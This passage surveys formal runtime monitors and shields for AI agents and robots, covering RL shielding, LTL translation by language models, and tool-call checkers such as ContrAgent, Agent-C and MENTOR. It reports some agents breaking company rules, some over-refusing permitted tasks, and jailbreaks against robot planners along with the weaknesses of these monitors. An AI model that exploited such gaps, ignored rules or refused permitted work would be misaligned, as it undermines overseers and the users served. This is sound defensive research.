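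These tasks suited shielding because the researchers could write a good abstraction of each one, and for the two grids the abstraction was exact. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the method's main downside. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shielding is still rarely applied in reinforcement learning research, although its theory is well developed. The paper also offers software that connects shields to a standard training interface.

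### Allowing a small risk

A shield that guards against every possible event can prevent an agent from making progress, for the same reason that a planner whose first priority is to minimise violations may never let a robot leave its starting point. Probabilistic shields instead keep the total probability of a violation below a limit.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy solely to avoid violations. The shield allows the agent's action if the risk of a violation would stay below a threshold with the backup policy in control from the next step on. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. The per-step thresholds must sum to no more than the limit on total risk. An agent that took a new 1% risk at each of 100 steps would violate the rule with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 0.01% per step, the probability would stay below 1%.

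The transition probabilities are usually unknown. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn an interval MDP from samples and build the shield for its worst case. Their shield gives the agent a *violation budget*, the probability with which it may still violate the specification. For example, if an agent with a budget of 0.1 takes an action that leads to two equally likely states, it may continue with a budget of 0.2 in one and 0 in the other.

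The tests covered two versions each of three simulated tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair and an overall confidence of 95%. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met it whenever the program could build one. With too few samples, the program sometimes could not build a shield, or built one so restrictive that the agent earned little reward.

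If none of 10 samples of an action led to an unsafe state, the 95% interval for the true probability of reaching one still extends up to 31%. If none of 20,000 samples did, the upper limit is about 0.02%. Each measured safety rate came from only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the main evidence for the guarantee is the proof.

### Robots steered by language models

A language model that plans for a robot does not reliably follow safety rules given in its prompt. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) compares putting the rules in the prompt with using an external monitor. A person states the rules in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and experts check the formulas. An automaton then tests each action the planner proposes. If the action would make the formulas impossible to satisfy, the monitor blocks it, a language model explains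 the violation, and the planner tries again.

In one example, a robot in the kitchen has to reach the toilet. It may enter the bathroom only after the living room, and the living room only after the bedroom. The planner first proposes the bathroom, then the living room, and after two explanations starts with the bedroom. The monitor also blocks the planner from declaring the task finished while the verdict is "false so far", so it can enforce rules such as "close the fridge if you have opened it", which a monitor that reacts only to settled violations would miss.

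The researchers ran the language model GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each, and on a set of navigation tests with four rooms. They also ran two tasks with up to ten rules on a real four-legged robot. In the table, the first number is the share of runs that completed the task, and the second is the share that broke no rules.

| Method | Four rooms | Household tasks | Real robot |
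|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% / 38% | 94% / 30% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% / 56% | 100% / 56% | 98% / 34% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% / 84% | 88% / 94% | – |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |

Rules in the prompt worked worst when there were many. With more than five rules, every run on the real robot violated at least one. The 100% figures assume correct grounding. The simulator supplied the true propositions, and the robot tests assumed no mechanical failures. The monitor also has no model of an adversarial environment, so it does not look ahead to possible changes in the environment as the water tank's shield does.

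RoboGuard, presented by Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, addresses a different threat, a user who wants the robot to do harm. It gives a second language model general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and the robot's current map. This model does not receive the user's request, so the user cannot use the request to make it ignore the rules. It writes formulas for the objects on the map, for instance G ¬goto(person_1), and an automaton checks the planner's whole plan against them. Because a plan is finite, the automaton can give a verdict at the plan's last step, but every new plan needs a new check.

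The main test used an automated *jailbreak*, a search for prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers tried 70 harmful requests, such as to collide with a person or block an emergency exit, in each of three simulated settings. RoboGuard reduced the share of cases in which the robot's planner adopted a harmful plan from 92.3% to 2.3%. The share rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it. RoboGuard also allowed all ten harmless tasks.

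On a real wheeled robot, the jailbreak succeeded on all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and on none with it. Even if the requests were independent, zero successes out of 35 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 8%. The remaining weakness is in the formulas, not the automaton. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the second model reasoned step by step before writing formulas, and 12.8% when it did not. The formulas also depend on the map, so when the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them, RoboGuard had no relevant formula until the robot's sensors added a person to the map.

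Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, again treat shielding as a game against the environment. A language model turns commands such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a short string of bits for gait, speed, turning and posture. Another string describes the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery. *SafeTap* computes the shield in advance from rules such as "speed at most 3 on slippery ground" and "no galloping on steep slopes", covering every sequence of conditions that the environment model allows.

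The experiments used four types of simulated four-legged robot, each tested in 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps. Without the shield, there were 495 violations under human commands and 560 when a language model also planned the route, or about one per scenario. With the shield, there were none. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds of the 20 available per step.

The construction guarantees zero violations as long as the simulator stays within the model, so the result is stronger evidence that the software works than of how a physical robot would behave. Some of the rules, such as "high speed must eventually be followed by low speed", are not safety properties. A shield that chooses replacement actions can enforce such a rule by slowing the robot, but no 1,000-step test can show that the rule was violated.

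### After a block

Halting is the simplest response, but it suits only an agent that can stop without harm. In the water tank, doing nothing can leave the valve open. RoboGuard rejects an unsafe plan as a whole. Its algorithm then returns only the safety formula, so another component still has to find something for the robot to do, although Ravichandran and colleagues describe the output as a safe plan that follows the user's wishes as far as possible.

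Replacing an unsafe action keeps the system running but can change the task. When Rodríguez and Sánchez gave their robots odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield removed all 123 violations but lowered the average speed from 10.95 to 7.08. A ranked list of actions, as in the early grid experiments, lets the shield select a replacement closer to the agent's original choice.

Asking the agent again after a block lets it look for another way to do the task, but this takes time and may produce the same proposal. Yang, Raman and colleagues therefore tell the language model why the action was blocked, since a block alone gives it no new information. In the locomotion tests, these explanations reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59%, and the rest still had to be blocked.

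None of these responses ensures that the agent finishes its task. A shield guarantees that the agent always has a permitted action, but that action may be to wait. Suppose a robot has to pass through a doorway, and its abstraction allows a person to step in the way at any moment. The shield may then keep the robot outside forever, even though a real person would leave within a minute. The safety rule stays "true so far" and the task stays "false so far", so neither verdict shows that the robot is stuck.

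If transition probabilities are available, a planner can detect a conflict between the rules and the task in advance. It removes the blocked actions from the MDP and computes the highest remaining probability of satisfying the task. If that probability is 0, the task is impossible under the rules, and the agent should report this before it starts. Yang, Raman and colleagues ran three tests with rules that contradicted the task. Their system stopped without breaking any rules, while planners given the rules in the prompt tried to complete the task anyway and broke them.

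An incorrect formula can also block a task that the intended rules allow. This is why the Safety Chip completed 76% of the four-room tests with unchecked formulas, compared with 98% after experts corrected the translations.

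## Turning natural-language rules into formulas (2022–2026)

Every guarantee described so far applies to a formula that someone has to write. If the formula does not match what its author meant, the planner maximises the probability of satisfying the wrong rule, and the shield prevents violations of that same wrong rule. Having experts correct the formulas, as the Safety Chip does, helps only if they notice the errors.

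### How well people write and read formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), the first study of misconceptions about LTL, began with a research talk. A roboticist made a mistake in a short introduction to the logic, and nobody pointed it out, although some of the audience knew LTL. Two people who were there wondered how common such mistakes were and, with two co-authors, tested students from a university logic course and researchers who had already worked with LTL. In the first round, 90 students produced and answered questions. In three later rounds, participants translated short English sentences into LTL, translated formulas into English, and judged whether a formula was true on a given trace.

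| Participants | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

Greenman and colleagues chose the questions that had revealed the most misconceptions in the first round, so the error rates are probably higher than for everyday formulas. But the sentences were short and described simple things, such as a panel with three lights. Writing formulas, which a designer has to do, was harder than reading them for every group.

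The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". For example, a participant would write G (red → blue) where the correct answer was G (red → G blue), which keeps the blue light on from then on. When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students read "until" as "weak until". A designer with this misconception would write "do not pay before approval" as ¬pay U approved, which also requires approval to happen eventually.

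Some participants wrote (G red) U ¬red, which combines "red is on forever" with "until red is off". This formula is true on every trace where the red light is off at the first step, because the left-hand side of "until" then doesn't have to hold at any step, so Greenman and colleagues are wrong to call it unsatisfiable.

A person can also read a formula without knowing what it allows an agent to do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people the map of a simple capture-the-flag game and a formula in signal temporal logic. Participants judged whether the formula was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win the game), allowed a losing plan, or could not be satisfied by any plan. Each person judged 30 cases, and on average 45% of the answers were correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas were valid, so always answering "valid" would have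 scored about 50%.

Participants did lean towards that answer. They judged most valid formulas correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed a loss, which a safety check has to catch. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve the results. The 13 participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

In a follow-up study, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked some of their 55 participants to draw example routes before judging whether a formula was valid. To call a formula invalid, for instance, they had to draw a route that satisfied it and still lost. Participants chose between two answers and were right 65% of the time overall, and drawing routes made no significant difference. Participants in both studies had to consider every possible plan, which takes more than comparing a sentence with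 a formula. But a person who approves a formula for a real agent needs to know what the agent could do under it.

### One sentence, three formulas

Even a designer who makes no mistakes in LTL has to decide what the English sentence means. Suppose the instructions for a customer-service agent contain the rule "confirm before each refund". Each step of the trace contains at most one event, and W stands for "weak until". The rule has at least three readings:

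- **Once:** ¬refund W confirm. The agent needs one confirmation before its first refund.
- **Each time:** (¬refund W confirm) ∧ G (refund → X (¬refund W confirm)). After every refund, the agent needs a new confirmation before the next one.
- **Directly before:** ¬refund ∧ G (X refund → confirm). The step just before every refund must be a confirmation.

The table shows three traces, each followed by empty steps forever.

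| Trace | Once | Each time | Directly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| {confirm}, {refund}, {refund} | true | false | false |
| {confirm}, ∅, {refund} | true | true | false |
| {confirm}, {refund}, {confirm}, {refund} | true | true | true |

Under "once", an agent could issue a hundred refunds after a single confirmation. Under "directly before", it could not look up the customer's account between the confirmation and the refund. The company probably means "each time", but if runs end, a run whose last step is a properly confirmed refund would violate that formula, because X is false at the last step. Replacing X with ¬X¬, which is true at the last step, solves this.

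All three formulas also accept a run in which the agent confirms a refund for order 1 and then refunds order 2. To exclude this run, the designer needs separate propositions for each order i and the formula ¬refundᵢ W confirmᵢ.

A manager who cannot write any of these formulas can probably still say whether the first trace is acceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses such judgements to learn formulas for finite traces. Its program keeps a large set of candidate formulas, asks a person to label traces as acceptable or not, and discards every candidate that conflicts with a label. For the refund rule, labels for the first two traces are enough to choose among the three readings. If the intended rule is not among the candidates, a wrong one may still match every label.

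### Translation by language models

Language models can now write the formula, but the same ambiguities remain. In *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate and collected 36, at least nine of them ambiguous. One was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps". The expert meant G (a → (b ∨ X b)), but the tool produced G (a → X X b). The trace {a}, ∅, {b} satisfies the tool's formula but not the expert's.

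The tool shows which part of the sentence it translated into which part of the formula, so a user can correct one part and rerun the translation. With OpenAI's model Codex, 16 of the 36 first translations (44.4%) matched what the expert meant. After up to three rounds of corrections, 31 did (86.1%). The researchers had the experts' formulas available when they made these corrections, so 86.1% is what someone who already knows the right answer could achieve.

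Newer models do better, but they still make many errors on complicated formulas. In June 2026, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues published a benchmark of 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated random formulas, used fixed rules to turn them into stiff English, and had three language models paraphrase the result. A translation counts as correct if the program Spot finds it equivalent to the original formula, even if the two look different. Claude Opus 4.7 got 67.7% right without examples in the prompt and 69.0% with a few. GPT-5.5 got 62.8% and 66.8%.

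Accuracy fell with larger formulas, more deeply nested temporal operators, and larger automata. Sentence length mattered much less. Claude Opus 4.7's score dropped to 48.4% when the sentences described a robot moving between coloured regions instead of abstract propositions.

Random formulas are often stranger than the rules people write, which probably makes the benchmark harder than everyday use. The paraphrases also caused errors. The researchers reviewed the paraphrases that every tested model had failed on and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. They did not review paraphrases that at least one model got right, so the check was very unlikely to lower the scores.

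*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that current models handled most of its realistic requirements well. One typical error was reversing an implication. For example, the rule that every refund must be logged translates to G (refund → logged), but the reversed formula, G (logged → refund), allows unlogged refunds. Another typical error was translating only half of a rule. Given a requirement that only the person who started a call can talk while the others listen, models often covered the speaker or the listeners but not both.

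### Valid syntax and correct meaning

A program can check immediately whether a formula is grammatical, and it can force a model to write only grammatical formulas. *LTLGuard* (2026) applies this constraint to small models and also adds relevant examples to the prompt. With Mistral-7B, the share of grammatical formulas rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% had the right meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system trained to translate rules into formulas, 93.7% of formulas were grammatical and 27.8% were equivalent to the correct one. Most of its wrong formulas would therefore pass a syntax check, and a planner or monitor would accept them without a warning.

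Models still make syntax errors in less common formal languages. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, tested 25 open-weight models on TLA+, a language engineers use to describe whole systems. With the best prompting method, 24.9% of the specifications were syntactically correct and 8.6% passed an automatic check of the system's behaviour.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. They report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the correct meaning on Planetarium, a benchmark in which models write planning problems in PDDL, a language for describing a starting situation and a goal. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without examples, which wrote valid syntax in 96.1% of cases, and the higher figure is for the best fine-tuned model. Because Planetarium tests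 PDDL, not LTL, the June benchmark is a better guide to how well recent models translate rules into LTL.

### Bounding the error rate

Designers who cannot check every formula may want to know how often the translator is wrong. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose a success rate of 1 − α. It builds a formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step, it queries a language model several times with the same question and records how often each answer comes up.

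Frequent answers can still be wrong, so the program is first calibrated on sentences with known formulas. For each sentence, it records the correct answer's lowest frequency across all steps. If there are 99 calibration sentences and the user wants a 95% success rate, the program picks a threshold, such as 0.3, that the correct answers reached at every step in 95 of the 99 sentences. For a new sentence from the same source, the correct answer will reach this threshold at every step with probability at least 95%.

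In the paper's example, the robot has to pick up a red box and take it to storage. After the program has written "eventually", the model suggests the red box in 75% of its valid answers and a green bottle in 25%. With a threshold of 0.3, only the red box remains and the program continues. With a threshold of 0.2, both remain, so the program asks a second model and keeps the answers on which the two models agree. If several answers still remain, the user chooses.

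In tests, the method translated about 99% of new instructions correctly and had a user intervention rate of 0.378%. In one comparison, adding the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

The guarantee covers only sentences that come from the same distribution as the calibration sentences. A company that calibrates on robot commands has no guarantee for its refund policy, although Sundarsingh and colleagues report good results on some unfamiliar instructions. Someone also has to write the correct formulas for calibration, and the user has to choose correctly when asked, which the studies of people suggest they may not do. The success rate also applies to only one sentence at a time. If a manual has 50 rules and each translation is correct with probability 99%, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 are correct is only about 61%.

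### Checking a translation against rules and test traces

Designers can also check a formula against safety rules they already trust. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, Li, Tian and Zhong (2025) test whether every trace that satisfies the new formula also satisfies a given set of safety rules. If not, a language model uses a counterexample to revise the formula. In their tests, none of the final formulas violated the rules. This check does not show that a formula matches the original sentence, and it works only if the safety rules are correct.

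The paper's own example illustrates the risk. It is a traffic rule of the form

G ((straight ∨ right) → (right → (straight → left))) → G (straight_1km ∧ arrived).

The right-hand side requires that the car has already arrived at every step, including the first, so it is false for any car that still has to drive. For such a car, the rule can be true only if the left-hand side fails at some step, where the car turns right and goes straight but does not turn left. Taken literally, this safety rule forces the car to do that at least once, which is presumably unintended.

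Test traces can expose such errors without a set of trusted formulas. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, published in October 2026, use them to translate company manuals into LTL for a shield that checks an agent's tool calls. One of their manuals covers business travel. It requires the agent to check the distance before booking and forbids flights under 500 km:

- ¬(train_booked ∨ flight_booked) W distance_checked
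- G (distance_small → G ¬flight_booked)

An agent could satisfy both formulas by checking the distance and then stopping, so the specification also requires a successful booking before the run ends. Each proposition refers to a particular route, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not allow the agent to book a trip to Montreal.

Three language model agents and an ordinary program produce the formulas together. For the refund rule, the process could go as follows:

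1. The *translator* reads the manual and writes the "once" formula.
2. The *evaluator* writes test traces from the manual and labels each one as compliant or not. One trace has a single confirmation followed by two refunds, and the evaluator labels it as non-compliant.
3. The program, called the *conflict checker*, evaluates the formula on every trace. It finds that the formula accepts this one and reports the disagreement.
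4. The translator changes the formula to "each time", or disputes the label by pointing to the text of the manual. In that case, the evaluator reviews the label.
5. The *orchestrator* coordinates the revisions and settles any remaining disagreement by consulting the manual.

The process repeats until the formulas agree with all the labels or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues write that success is some evidence that the formulas are consistent with the manual, but not proof that they capture every requirement correctly.

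An error in translating the refund rule could remain undetected if every test trace contains at most one refund, because "once" and "each time" then give the same verdict on every trace. More traces do not help if the translator and the evaluator both read the rule as "once", because the evaluator will label the second refund as compliant. The manual's author could catch this shared misreading by checking the labels on a few traces, which requires no knowledge of LTL. If no formula over the available propositions can express a requirement, revising the formula will not capture it.

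## Checking the tool calls of language model agents (2025–2026)

A language model produces only text, so an agent built on one can issue a refund or send an email only by calling a *tool*, a function that the surrounding software provides. The model writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, the software runs the function, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step.

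Tool calls suit temporal rules well because each call is a separate step, an agent has a fixed list of tools, and a program can read a call's name and arguments directly. A monitor may need a vision system to determine whether a robot is in the kitchen, but it needs only a simple comparison to determine whether an agent has called issue_refund with an amount of 50. The software can also check each call before running it.

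A check on single calls is not enough, because many violations lie in the order of calls that are harmless on their own. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give four examples of rules that such a check cannot enforce:

- The agent may issue a refund only after a policy check.
- Nobody may change a file after its money-laundering check.
- The agent may make at most two transfers.
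- After reading untrusted content, the agent needs a new confirmation before it sends anything.

For each rule, they construct a violating trace in which every call also occurs in some compliant trace.

Three recent systems, ContrAgent, Agent-C (December 2025) and MENTOR (October 2026), check each tool call against temporal rules before the tool runs. MENTOR uses formulas that its agents translate from company manuals.

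### One refund request

Suppose a customer asks for a refund of $50. In ContrAgent's example, the company requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and limits refunds to $42. One way to write this is

(¬refund U approved) ∧ G (refund → within_limit).

When the agent proposes a call, a program first determines which propositions are true. *Refund* is true if the tool is issue_refund, and *within_limit* is true if the amount is at most 42. *Approved* depends on what the tool check_policy returns, so the program can evaluate it only after that tool has run. The program adds each result to the same step as the call that produced it, so "next" always refers to the agent's next action.

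The automaton takes as input only whether *within_limit* is true, not the amount itself, so it stays small even though there are infinitely many possible amounts. Counters work the same way, so "at most two transfers" becomes a proposition that must always hold.

| Call the agent proposes | True propositions | Automaton | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| issue_refund, $50 | {refund} | *start* to *failed* | Blocked, approval is missing |
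| check_policy | {approved}, once the result arrives | *start* to *approval seen* | Allowed |
| issue_refund, $50 | {refund} | *approval seen* to *failed* | Blocked, amount is too high |
| issue_refund, $42 | {refund, within_limit} | stays in *approval seen* | Allowed |

ContrAgent blocks a call if the call would make the verdict "settled false". It then removes the call from the trace, which returns the automaton to its previous state. It also sends the model a message with the rule's identifier, a short explanation and, where possible, the next action to take. After the first block, for example, the message could name check_policy as the next call. A designer can also have ContrAgent replace the call with a safer one or refer the case to a person.

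If *approved* meant only that the agent had called check_policy, the agent could issue the refund even after the policy service had rejected it.

### Facts from outside the call

The refund may also have to go back to the card the customer paid with. The call contains an order number and a payment method for the refund, but not how the customer originally paid. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules can include conditions that look up such facts in the tools' data, using read-only functions that the tools' developers provide. The rule language also has operators such as "before" and "after".

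In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, although its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human employee.

However, the formula, which Kamath and colleagues call a faithful translation, is looser than the policy. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, while the formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". A gift card that does not belong to the customer would satisfy this condition, so another rule or the refund tool would have to reject it.

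Some rules also match values across calls. Before an Agent-C agent opens an order, it must have looked up a user by email, and the order must belong to that user. Expressing this in plain LTL would require separate propositions for every order.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that companies supply for agents. In one recorded run, from a vision system for self-driving cars, the agent estimated how the camera had moved, used the estimate to find moving objects, and validated the final output. Every call looked normal, but the agent never validated the estimate, which the rule required it to do before using it.

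VIGIL found 69 of the 72 runs that contained violations and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 that didn't. AgentSpec, an earlier system that decides at each pending call, found 34 of the 72. One of VIGIL's false alarms occurred because the translation of a rule about bulk calendar changes dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

Tasks and tool results often arrive as free text. ContrAgent only compares text with fixed patterns, whereas MENTOR uses a language model, the *labeler*, to convert text into labels such as "at least 500 km". The rest of MENTOR's check is deterministic but relies on these labels. Anand and colleagues tested different labelers on patient-treatment tasks, with Qwen3 as the agent. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, the agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of the tasks. With each of five open-weight models not specially trained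 for labeling, this fell to between 2% and 7%, far below what the agent achieved without any shield. With a small open-weight model trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it was 68%.

### Who broke the rule

A violation is not always the agent's fault. The policy service might return invalid data, for example, and the agent might then issue a refund that it should not have issued. ContrAgent therefore divides each rule into an *assumption* about the environment and a *guarantee* that the agent has to keep if the assumption holds. Together they form a *contract*, a concept from the design of physical systems. Each half has its own automaton, and the two automata together give the contract one of three values:

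- *Idle*: the assumption is settled false.
- *Fail*: the guarantee is settled false, but the assumption is not.
- *Active*: neither of these applies, although the agent may still have a duty to fulfil.

An operator can thus see whether to investigate the agent or the service it depends on. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that would break an assumption, but this does not undo what the tool has already done.

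For a finished session, the contract works like an ordinary implication, so it has the weakness that robust LTL was meant to remove. Suppose the agent issues a refund without approval at step 3, and the policy service returns invalid data at step 9. The assumption is then false for the whole session, so ContrAgent gives a final verdict of *idle* and does not treat the refund as a violation. During a live run, ContrAgent would have blocked the refund at step 3, when the assumption still held. Xiao and colleagues prove that the live and final verdicts agree if the assumption holds throughout and the guarantee is a safety property.

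ContrAgent also evaluates each contract separately, so it can miss a conflict between two of them. Suppose one contract requires a confirmation message at some point after every refund, and another forbids messages after the agent has closed the customer's ticket. If the agent closes the ticket and then proposes a refund, each contract can still be satisfied on its own, so ContrAgent allows the refund. But the agent can no longer satisfy both. ContrAgent tests before deployment whether all contracts can hold together, but these two pass that test because both hold if the agent sends the confirmation before it closes the ticket.

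Agent-C would block this refund. It translates the whole specification into first-order logic, adds the trace so far and the proposed call, and uses the solver Z3 to test whether any continuation could satisfy all of these constraints. This is a harder computation than ContrAgent's checks, which took about 0.1 milliseconds per call on a laptop with 38 to 65 contracts loaded. Agent-C allows its solver up to two minutes and rejects the call if the solver finds no solution in that time.

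### Finding a call that is allowed

When Agent-C rejects a call from an open-weight model, it deletes the text back to the start of the tool's name and has the model continue from there. Providers of commercial models do not give users the token probabilities that this requires, so Agent-C sends those models the whole request again. On retail tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% without a violation when Agent-C deleted only part of the text, compared with 36.5% when it repeated the request, and the model wrote about 40% less text. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message with possible reasons for the failure to the model's input.

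Blocking a call without naming an alternative can leave the agent stuck. Anand and colleagues describe a task in which a user asks for a business-class flight that the company's travel rules do not allow, so the agent should book economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but 5 runs ended without any booking. On another travel task, DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call, blocked 50 calls in a row. It required the user's confirmation even for looking up flights, although the manual did not.

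MENTOR computes its advice in advance. Like the shield for the water tank, it treats the rules as a game between the agent and its environment. In each state of the game, a *strategy template* marks some calls as unsafe and others as *progressing*, meaning they help fulfil an open duty. The table shows this for the business travel manual and a trip of more than 500 km.

| Situation | Unsafe calls | Progressing calls |
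|---|---|---|
| Distance not checked | Book a train, book a flight, finish | Check the distance |
| Distance checked, nothing booked | Finish | Book the trip |
| Booking confirmed | None of these | Finish |

If the agent tries to book too early, MENTOR quotes the relevant sentence from the manual and gives the exact call that checks the distance. If the agent checks the distance a second time, the call is safe but makes no progress, so MENTOR lets it run and adds a reminder that the booking is still open. A solver checks the arguments separately, and for the business-class request it suggests the same call with economy class.

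Of the methods these systems use, this advice is the most similar to the progression measure for robots that cannot complete their whole task. Both use the remaining requirements to identify steps that bring the agent closer to success, but progression also ranks incomplete outcomes, which MENTOR's template does not.

If every flight and train is sold out, for example, the duty to book stays open, because a failed booking does not fulfil it. MENTOR then keeps blocking the agent from finishing, unless the formula contains an exception for this case or the agent reaches a preset number of calls. In one set of tests, this limit was 25 calls, after which the agent could finish with duties still open. The designer therefore has to write acceptable fallbacks into the formula, as with the delivery robot.

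Advice also helps only if the model follows it. In one task, the small model Llama 3.1 8B had to treat a patient with low magnesium, and the rules required it to check the food inventory before giving the patient anything. MENTOR blocked the model's attempt to give milk and advised it to check the inventory. The model called other tools instead, repeated the blocked call, and left the patient untreated.

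MENTOR has a second method for such cases, the *token shield*, which changes the model's output probabilities. It gives probability zero to text that can only lead to an unsafe tool name. It also raises the probability of progressing calls, and the increase grows the longer the model goes without making one. With the token shield, the same model checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, and developers must adapt it to each model's format for tool calls.

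### Duties at the end of a session

An agent cannot conclusively violate a rule such as "send a confirmation after every refund" while the session is still running, because it could still send the confirmation. All three systems therefore also check whether the session may end, but none can force the model to make the missing call.

| | Agent-C | ContrAgent | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it checks a call | A logic solver tests all rules together | Two automata for each contract | A precomputed game, and a solver for arguments |
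| Facts outside the call | Queries to the tools' data | Stored values and counters | Labels from a language model |
| After a block | The model writes another call | Reason and, where possible, next action | A specific permitted call, or changed token probabilities |
| Duty still open at the end | The session ends with an error | A reminder, then a recorded failure | The agent cannot finish before the call limit |

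Developers who have laid out an agent's possible steps as a graph can find some problems before the agent runs. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) combines this graph with a rule's automaton, much as a planner combines an MDP with an automaton, and searches for any path that leads to a violation. In a test on 18 workflows, 55% broke a rule requiring human approval, but the researchers wrote the workflows themselves, so this figure can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in practice.

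### Why conformance reaches 100%

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays customers who contact a shop or an airline. They added 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the rules forbid. Agent-C raised *conformance*, the share of runs without a violation, from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These averages combine ordinary and adversarial tasks, which differ a great deal.

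| Model and tasks | Conformance, without and with Agent-C | Completed without violation, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% / 100% | 76.5% / 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% / 100% | 42.0% / 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, adversarial, shop | 23.5% / 100% | – |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% / 100% | 71.0% / 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% / 100% | 38.0% / 42.8% |
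| GPT-5, adversarial, shop | 70.6% / 100% | – |

The 100% conformance follows from how Agent-C works. At the start, the empty trace can still be extended to satisfy the rules, and Agent-C allows a call only if this remains possible afterwards. When the model tries to end the session, Agent-C checks that the trace satisfies the rules as it stands. Every session that ends without an error therefore complies, whichever model wrote the calls. If researchers measure conformance with the same rules, they cannot find a violation in these sessions unless the software has a bug.

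The score would still be 100% if the formulas misstated the company's policy, as the gift card condition may do. An agent that refused every request would also score 100% on rules that only forbid actions. The rate of harm fell from as much as 29.4% to zero, but this is not independent evidence, because a run counted as harmful only if it also violated the policy.

The share of tasks completed is more informative, since it could have fallen. It rose by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points in all four ordinary comparisons with commercial models. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, which counted a run as a failure if it finished the task but broke a rule. Agent-C gave the model a chance to correct such runs. Weaker models gained more. Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% of the shop tasks without Agent-C and 53.3% with it, compared with 37.4% under AgentSpec and 9.6% under DynaGuard.

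### Scores against other methods

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. SOPBench covers customer service in seven settings, including banks, hotels and libraries. The rules permit what the customer wants in some tasks and forbid it in others. *Success* is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and *safety* is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action did not go through.

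| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

ContrAgent raised safety from 32% to 98% compared with an agent that was not given the rules, but by only 4 points compared with an agent that had the rules in its prompt. Its main advantage over the prompted agent was that it still completed the permitted tasks. The prompted agent refused too often, especially when there were many rules. On tasks with ten or more rules, it completed 18% of what the rules allowed, while the ContrAgent agent completed all of it. With a weaker version of Gemini, the prompted agent's safety dropped to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%.

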